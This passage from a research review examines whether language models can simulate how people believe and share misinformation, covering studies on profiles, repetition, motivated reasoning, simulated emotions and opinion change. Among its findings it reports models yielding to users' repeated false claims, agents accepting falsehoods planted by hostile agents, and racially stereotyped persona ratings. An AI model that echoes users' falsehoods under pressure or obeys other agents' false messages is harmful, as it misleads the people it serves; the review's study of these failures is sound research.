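This gives 0.831 × (0.17 ÷ 0.244)², or about .40. The same calculation gives about .56 for climate beliefs and .32 for Korean politics. All three are still higher than the human figures of .07, .10 and .23, but for Korean politics most of the gap may come from averaging. These estimates are too low if the models use the profiles in different but consistent ways, because averaging then also removes variation that the profile could have predicted.

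It is less certain that models exaggerate the link between belief and sharing. If a model's quirks in judging belief were unrelated to its quirks in judging sharing, the correlation for a typical setting would be about .52 on health, below the human figure of .606, and about .76 on climate, far above the human figure of .418. The true values are probably higher, since a model that misjudges a profile on one question is likely to misjudge it on the other. The exaggeration is therefore fairly well established for climate, but averaging could account for much of it on health.

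*Beyond the Mean*, which did not average over models, found that the simulated links between traits and discernment were between half and about one and a half times as strong as in people, depending on the method. Simulations therefore often exaggerate these links, but not always.

### Why do personal networks matter less in simulations?

Removing the network measures substantially reduced the regressions' predictive power for real people, but reduced it little or not at all for simulated respondents. For the simulated respondents, removing attitudes and habits reduced it a great deal. People and simulations differed most on trust in science, political leaning and social media use. People who trust scientists tend to believe fewer false health claims, but the simulations greatly overstated how much such traits matter.

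A personal network could plausibly affect belief, since friends repeat claims and a claim may seem more credible when a friend vouches for it. Choi, Young and Ferrara also cite a 2024 study by Facciani and Steenbuch-Traberg in which the make-up of people's networks predicted whether they believed and shared false headlines. But people also choose friends who think as they do, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate that from the network's influence on belief. The network's contribution is also small in absolute terms. The entire profile explained only 7% of the variation in health beliefs, and the network accounts for just part of that.

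To find out why the models behaved differently, the team examined 42,583 explanations that models had written alongside their answers. Three language models listed the profile features each explanation relied on, and the team counted a feature only if all three listed it. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and network features rarely did. This pattern agrees with the regressions, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

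The researchers also searched the public training data of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for passages that mention a profile feature together with misinformation. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared often in the 187 passages they found. Models may have learned from their training text that these features matter. The evidence is weak because each search returned at most ten passages and nobody retrained a model on different text to see whether its answers changed.

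The overall pattern remained when the prompts gave summary scores for network information such as density. This counts against another possible explanation, that network information is harder to use because a model has to work out density from a list of who knows whom, while a profile states political leaning outright.

### BeliefSim and the beliefs of groups

*BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model the typical beliefs of a participant's demographic group helps it predict whether the participant called a claim true or false. One dataset came from the development of the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), in which 409 Americans judged 100 headlines. In the other, PANDORA, 318 people each judged three rumours about news events.

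The researchers sorted beliefs into seven dimensions:

- worldview and identity
- trust in sources of knowledge
- cognitive style
- conspiracy mentality
- morals and values
- emotion
- heuristics, or mental shortcuts

The participants had not answered questions on all of these, so the researchers filled the gaps with the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. For each of 126 questions, they looked up the most common answer in a demographic group, such as women or people aged 60 and over, and gave it to the model as the participant's own belief. Some questions are only loosely related to the trait they represent. For example, satisfaction with life represents emotion, and trouble deciding which moral rules to follow represents cognitive style.

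This method assigns the same beliefs to everyone in a group, so it cannot predict how individuals within the group will differ. If 70% of women reject a headline, a model that gives the same answer for every woman can be right for at most 70% of them.

When prompted without any information about the person, the models matched 88.9% of the MIST judgements on average, compared with 90.9% when the prompt included group beliefs and demographics. On PANDORA, the figure rose from 56.8% to 65.6%. But Borah and colleagues chose the belief dimension with the highest accuracy after seeing the results, which favours the condition with beliefs. The results for individual models in their appendix suggest smaller gains, averaging 0.7 percentage points on MIST and 1.5 on PANDORA.

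The 88.9% is suspiciously high. In Maertens and colleagues' large American sample, people got an average of 14 out of 20 MIST headlines right and their scores varied widely, so no single set of answers could match nearly all of their judgements. But Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, supposedly matched 96% of judgements with no information about the participants.

A probable explanation is that many of the scores without personal information measure whether the model knew which headlines were false. The appendix lists how often each of seven models agreed with participants when it had no personal information, and separately how often it agreed with the facts. The two figures are identical to two decimal places in 11 of the 14 comparisons, which should not happen so often unless participants' answers were almost always correct.

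Borah and colleagues scored each prediction against the participant's own answer, and in the appendix they sorted claims by how much participants disagreed. On PANDORA, accuracy fell, as expected, from 58% on the least disputed claims to 43% on the most disputed. On MIST, it was 86% on the least disputed headlines and 88% on the most disputed. When people are split over a headline, a model that gives the same answer for a whole group should do little better than chance. This is another sign that the MIST scores reflect the truth of the headlines more than people's opinions of them.

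The researchers achieved the study's best-known result, an accuracy of 92%, by training in two phases. They first trained a small component, attached to an otherwise unchanged model, to predict how demographic groups answer the World Values Survey. They then froze this component and trained a second one to combine the first one's output with the text of a claim and predict whether a participant would call the claim true.

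On a later MIST study with new participants, this method reached 92.4% with Qwen, compared with 72% for ordinary training. The gap was smaller on held-out judgements from the original datasets, at 79% against 76%. The later study used headlines from the same pool as the training data, so the model may have learned how people usually answer each one. A fairer test would compare the model with a rule that always predicts the majority answer from the first study. The 92.4% is also not clearly better than the 88.9% for models with no personal information, because the two figures come from different participants and different headlines.

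The researchers also changed one detail of the profile, such as "male" to "female", and counted how often the prediction changed. With Meta's Llama-3-8B, changing the level of education altered 32% of predictions. The rate was 33% for claims on which both education groups had given the same pattern of answers, so education carried no information. This check apparently included only 36 cases. Mistral's model changed less than 1% of its predictions in either test, but some of its explanations relied on stereotypes, such as that a person who had not completed their education could not judge a claim.

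In another test, the researchers removed 70% of the belief statements to see whether demographics would make up for the loss. Adding demographics helped some models and made others worse.

After the two-phase training, swapping a person's demographic group changed almost no predictions. Borah and colleagues count this as a success because the model no longer relied on stereotypes. But if demographic group almost never affects the predictions, the model isn't simulating differences between groups, which was the purpose of the project.

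### Personality profiles

In *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*, Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to simulate 336 Americans from an earlier study. They gave the models each person's answers to a 30-item test of the Big Five personality traits, then had them rate the same 24 political headlines that the person had rated.

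In the original human study, more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and more extraverted people were worse. GPT-4o reproduced the links for the first three traits, but its results for extraversion and negative emotionality differed from people's.

This pattern could arise if the model simply associates good qualities with good judgement. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, open-mindedness and extraversion are all flattering traits, although in the human data extraversion went with poorer judgement. Pratelli and Petrocchi cite research in which language models favoured socially desirable answers on personality tests, including more extraversion, but they did not test this explanation against their own results.

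The findings in humans are also unsettled. Hubeny and colleagues found no reliable link between any Big Five trait and truth sensitivity, so a simulation that reproduces the links found in one sample may still be wrong about people in general. The simulation tests compare correlations across the whole sample, so they don't show whether each simulated counterpart answered like the person it represented.

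### Life stories

Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 160 life stories, each built around one specified feature, such as being elderly or distrusting scientists. They let it make up the other details so that the elderly characters, for example, would not all be the same caricature. GPT-4 then answered questions about true and false claims from each character's point of view. In a small trial, GPT-4 never refused to answer when given these life stories, but it refused in roughly 20% to 50% of cases when given more conventional profiles.

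The table compares their regression coefficients for belief in COVID-19 misinformation with those from the five-country survey of 2020. A negative coefficient means less belief.

| | Simulated | Real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Being female | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Education | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Conservatism | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Trust in scientists | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Trust in government | −0.01 | −0.01 |
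| Trust in journalists | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Six of the seven coefficients have the same sign in the simulation as in the human survey, although two of those are practically zero. Their sizes are harder to compare because the simulation used broad categories such as "young adult" and "elderly". GPT-4's training data may also have included the human results, since the survey appeared in 2020.

To reduce that problem, Ma and colleagues also asked 200 people recruited online about claims that fact-checkers had rejected only days before, in February 2024. Average belief was similar in people and simulations, and most of the links between traits and belief matched. Education was the main exception, because more educated people believed more of the false claims, while the simulation showed no link or the opposite one. The researchers suspect that this result came from their sample, in which two-thirds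 had at least a bachelor's degree. A model can't remember fact-checks of claims this new, but it could still rely on what it has read about who tends to believe misinformation.

GPT-4's answers were also consistent, with correlations above .89 between repeated runs, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Would stronger models or richer profiles help?

A stronger model does not always predict people's beliefs better. Among the settings that used the original prompt, GPT-5.1's answers correlated most strongly with real beliefs about Korean politics (.43, close to the regression's .48). On health beliefs, its correlation was only .19, and several other settings did better. Companies have since released more capable models, but they have little room to improve on health and climate unless the profiles contain more information or the models capture patterns that a linear regression misses.

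A person's earlier opinions seem especially useful for prediction. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched six models one-to-one with 391 people in Britain, who gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Given only demographics and personality, all six models failed to reproduce people's initial views and chose neutral positions too often. Given the real initial views, five of the six predicted the later ones with no systematic lean, though some still made large errors about individuals. The study used discussion topics, not false claims.

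Long interviews are the most promising source of information about a person so far. *Beyond the Mean* cites work by Park and colleagues, who gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The models predicted answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. That survey did not test belief in misinformation, and a two-hour interview costs far more than asking someone to judge 20 headlines. Interviewing would save money only if researchers could reuse the interviews for many studies.

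## Do language models react to repetition, motivation and emotion as people do?

Language models react to repeated claims, political identities and other people's opinions, but often not as people do, and the reaction varies from model to model. This is a problem for simulated social networks, in which copies of a model play users who read, judge and share posts. Simulating how a falsehood spreads requires these users to respond realistically to events such as seeing a rumour for the fifth time or reading a friend's objection to it. A model could match every survey answer and still get these reactions wrong, because a survey needs only one answer from each simulated respondent.

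Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite news articles 30 times in a row while playing one of 21 characters. After each rewrite, an automated check counted how many of ten facts from the original were missing. On average, about 5.5 facts were missing when GPT-4o played a young parent, and fewer than two when it played an investigative journalist or medical expert. Maurya and colleagues label an average loss of more than three facts "propaganda", although an article that had only become shorter could get the same score. They didn't compare the rewrites with retellings by real parents and journalists, so the results may reflect what GPT-4o has learned to associate with such people rather than what they do.

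### One post in five feeds

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer, on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. Participants first rated statements such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome" for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). They later rated the statements again on the same scale or a different one.

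Earlier exposure to a claim raised its truth ratings among both people and simulated participants, unless they had also rated its truth the first time. It did not raise the other three ratings. Familiarity can also make people like things more in general, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, so a rise in every rating might only mean that the claim had become more appealing.

GPT-3 did less well in a second experiment, on populist news. It reproduced several findings from a study of 7,286 people in 15 countries, including the surprising one that anti-immigrant framing made news less persuasive. But in the human study, the effect of populist framing also depended on how deprived people felt relative to others, and GPT-3 did not reproduce this.

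Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four newer models in a setting closer to social media. They told each model to act as a user scrolling through a news feed, who could comment on, reshare or ignore posts. The model saw five feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 each appeared once. The model then rated four statements, the repeated post and three new ones, from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

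The researchers did this for 100 statements, with ten different sets of surrounding posts and three identical runs of each. They tested three of the models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The full experiment produced 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
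| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4b (Google) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's ratings of truth or importance, but it lowered its ratings of how interesting and cheerful the statements were.

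Gemma and Qwen differ less than these labels suggest. Gemma's truth ratings rose about 0.5 points more than the average of its other three ratings, and Qwen's rose about 0.3 points more. Neither model matches Griffin's human participants, whose other ratings did not rise.

Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Gemma as the closest of the four to human behaviour, but it differs from people in another way that matters for misinformation. They summarised the effect of repetition on each model's average ratings with the equation

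repeated rating = new rating + offset + (new rating − 4) × tilt

The offset is how much repetition raises the rating of a statement that the model rates 4, the midpoint, when it is new. The tilt shows whether the rise is larger or smaller for more plausible statements. For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher temperature, the offset was 0.87 and the tilt −0.37. A statement that Gemma rates 2 when new would therefore rise to about 3.6, while one it rates 6 would rise only to about 6.1. Repetition thus raises Gemma's ratings most for implausible claims, whereas in people it does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible ones. In a network of Gemma agents, absurd rumours might therefore spread more easily than they would among people.

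The three identical runs gave practically the same ratings, even at the higher temperature, so running a model 30 times can't replace asking 30 people. The surrounding posts and the statement itself each accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings, so a researcher who tested only one feed could easily get an unrepresentative result.

The experiment also leaves out forgetting. When the model gave its ratings, all five feeds were still in its context window (the text it can draw on to answer). People rate claims from memory, and the effect of repetition shrinks with time.

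### Falsehoods repeated in conversation

Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a University of Arizona experiment that repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

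All seven models were easier to mislead on obscure topics, which resembles how knowledge can protect people from repeated claims. But a user who keeps insisting on something is also applying pressure, and models tend to agree with their users, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition as the feed experiment does. In another test, which used increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably.

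In another experiment, removing the repeated claims almost eliminated the false answers. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes agents scheduling meetings through shared message boards, where hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers then asked the question again in 220 cases where an agent had accepted this claim. With the whole conversation in view, 58% of the answers were still false. After the researchers removed the messages that their method had identified as supporting the claim, 2% were false.

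Removing only the most influential message left 50% of answers false, because other messages still supported the claim. Removing the same number of messages at random left 41% false. The agents' false answers therefore depended on text still in their input. Nobody can delete a rumour from a person's memory this way, so a correction or a deleted post may affect simulated users differently from real ones.

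### Political personas and motivational cues

Maurya and colleagues cite Dash and colleagues (2025), *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*, as evidence of motivated reasoning in models. Giving a model a persona (a character to play) reduced its accuracy by up to 9%. Models with political personas also tended to endorse what suited their assigned side, and prompts meant to remove this bias did not work.

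In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested models without personas by repeating four American studies in which researchers had tried to change people's motives. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total. In one, participants read about an energy law. Some thought they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them follow their party more closely. Others thought they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy.

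Pate and colleagues gave ten models the same information and questions. For each study, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, to see whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same in the models. A tau of 1 means that models and people ranked every pair of conditions in the same order, and 0 means no overall agreement. Where the human results were split by party, they used the Democrats' results, because most models lean left.

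| Topic | What the researchers varied | Models with enough answers | Agreement with people (tau) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy law | What participants expected to justify, party endorsements | 7 of 10 | −.03 to .53 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicised information, warnings, corrections | 4 of 10 | −.02 to .50 |
| Oil drilling and immigration | Party polarisation, strength of arguments | 4 of 10 | −.26 to .31 |
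| Tax cuts and a student bill | Party polarisation, personal importance | 7 of 10 | −.02 to .22 |

Only three of the 22 correlations were significantly above zero. Each study had only 12 to 26 conditions, so modest agreement would be hard to detect, but most of the correlations were small anyway. The highest, .53 for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, means the model and people put about three-quarters of the pairs of conditions in the same order.

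In two of the studies, participants also rated the arguments for and against each policy. People's average support closely tracked which side's arguments they rated stronger, with a tau of .79 in one study and .90 in the other. For the models, tau ranged from .19 to .77, so their ratings of the arguments predict their support for a policy less well than people's ratings do.

The table has gaps because Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a study if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. This rule excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four studies. Whether a model answered often depended on the information in the prompt, which is a further problem for simulations. If agents stop answering when a topic becomes divisive, a simulation will lose some of the exchanges it was built to reproduce.

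Pate's results are compatible with Dash's because the two tested different things. A model without a persona has no assigned party to defend, unlike a person who has to justify being a Republican. When a prompt assigns it a Republican persona, the model can use what it has learned about how Republicans answer. That is enough to make its judgements partisan, but doesn't mean it will respond as a Republican would when the motive changes.

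Pate and colleagues partly tested this by giving some models demographic profiles for the fracking and nanotubes study. The models still did not reproduce the human results, so a missing identity is probably not the whole explanation. But this was only one study, and it mainly varied whether the science was politicised, not party loyalty. A better test would give the same models political personas, then vary whether a claim suits their side and whether they are told they will have to justify their party or their opinion.

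### Simulated feelings

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, tested what emotions four small models express in response to headlines. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They asked each model to imagine it was capable of emotions and to choose between options such as "calm", "neutral" and "angry". The six scales covered mood, anger, fear, confidence, control and mental state.

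The models rated 1,000 true and 1,000 false headlines, once without a label and once, in a separate conversation, with a label giving the fact-checkers' verdict. Labelling false headlines as false raised the share of positive ratings from 15% to 68% and reduced the share of negative ones from 57% to 13%. Labelling true headlines as true made little difference. Only Nemotron's ratings of false headlines stayed mostly negative or neutral. Nemotron's answers also often depended on the order of the options, including for more than 60% of the labelled false headlines on the confidence scale.

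Relief is a reasonable response to learning that an alarming story is false, but people can also get angry, as Lühring's Austrian participants and the replies to community fact-checks suggest. When Llama was shown that a headline was false, its "calm" ratings rose from 7.5% to 99%. Agents that respond this way might not produce the angry replies that help a false post spread. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models were given a headline alone, while people online can also be angry at whoever posted it.

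AlDahoul and colleagues then told the models to answer as 12 personas, who differed in race (White, Black or Asian), gender and age (25 or 60). The models rated 300 true and 300 false headlines as each persona. In 82 of the 84 significant comparisons between Black and White personas, the models gave the Black personas more negative feelings.

The difference between Black and White personas also appeared on headlines that did not concern race, immigration or policing, so those topics do not explain it. The median odds ratio on these other headlines was 0.59, which means that if White personas received the more positive of two ratings half the time, Black personas would receive it about 37% of the time. The ratio was almost the same on headlines about race, at 0.61.

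The study compared personas with one another, not with real people, so it can't show how accurate the simulated feelings are. Real groups may react differently to some headlines, but a similar gap on unrelated topics suggests a general stereotype. A researcher who used these personas in a simulated network could mistake that stereotype for a finding about who gets upset by misinformation. The study also didn't measure belief or sharing, so it doesn't show whether an agent's simulated anger would affect either.

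### How models revise an opinion

Two studies from 2026 directly compared how models and the people they were simulating changed their opinions. In one, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, people in Britain read Reddit comments. Even when the models started from each person's real initial view, they changed their position more often than people did, though usually by a smaller amount.

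The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Their rankings were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating, with average correlations between −.04 and .02. Each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating, although people disagreed with one another.

The wording of the statement affected some models more than it affected people. Half of the participants saw a statement in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. After reading the comments, people's support fell by about 0.4 points in both groups. Support from Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour, but hardly at all when it was against.

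The researchers tested three models with and without information about each person's demographics and personality, and it made no consistent difference to accuracy. Those details barely predicted how the real participants changed their minds, so they could not have helped the models much.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a social network. In the original human experiment, people rated how much they believed a true or false political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could revise their own. They then chose whom to follow. The researchers had 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families take the role of each of 341 participants and repeat these steps, using statements about immigration and fuel.

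The measure of social influence was the correlation between how far a person's first rating was from the average of the other ratings they saw and how much they then changed it. Among people, the correlation was about .32. It was higher in 11 of the 12 models, significantly so in eight, and reached .55 in one. In the remaining model, a small Qwen model, it was close to zero.

This is fairly good evidence that the models conform more than people do. However, the first rating is part of both differences, so random variation in it produces a positive correlation even if nobody influences anyone. Someone who happens to give an unusually low first rating will probably be further below the group and give a higher rating next time. If the models' first ratings were more random than people's, this effect could explain part of their apparent conformity.

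Only nine models could choose which users to follow, because the others did not support the task's answer format. The average opinion of the users these models followed correlated strongly with the average opinion of the users that real participants followed. However, each model chose from the same list as the person it was simulating, so even random choices would produce some correlation. People chose users whose ratings differed from their own by 0.95 points on average. The gap was larger for seven of the nine models, which suggests that simulated users are less inclined than real ones to follow people who agree with them.

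### Can a simulated network be trusted?

Errors in a single reaction can grow over many rounds. Suppose that in each round people close 10% of the gap between their own opinion and a fixed group average, while simulated users close 20%. After ten rounds, 35% of the original gap remains among people but only 11% among the simulated users. The Reddit study describes a related problem, which it calls "simulation drift". Its models were reliable only when they started from people's real opinions, but after the first round a simulation starts from opinions the models produced. Many simulations don't use real opinions even in the first round, because their designers assign opinions at random.

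Most existing checks cover only the final result, such as whether a simulated network becomes as polarised as a real one. A simulation can pass such a check because its errors cancel out. For example, its users may be too easily persuaded but see too few opposing posts, which together could produce realistic polarisation. The simulation would then exaggerate the benefit of showing people more opposing posts. To trust its answer, researchers would need to test each step, including what users notice, believe and share, against people in the same situation.

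Most of the models in these experiments are small or older than the strongest available in late 2026. Researchers often choose small models because simulating a network with many users requires fast answers. The most capable models tested are probably Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both from the Reddit study, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The results for particular models may therefore be out of date, but greater capability has not reliably made simulations more human. In the Reddit study, larger models generally made smaller errors than smaller ones in the same family, yet the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

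A stronger model could be worse at simulating how people respond to misinformation, because it has to reproduce the mistakes of someone who believes a false claim even when it can recognise the claim as false. Two-thirds of the statements in Proma's experiment were false, and the six models that reason before answering gave the statements an average belief rating of 1.5 out of 4, compared with 2.3 for people. Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising the falsehoods.
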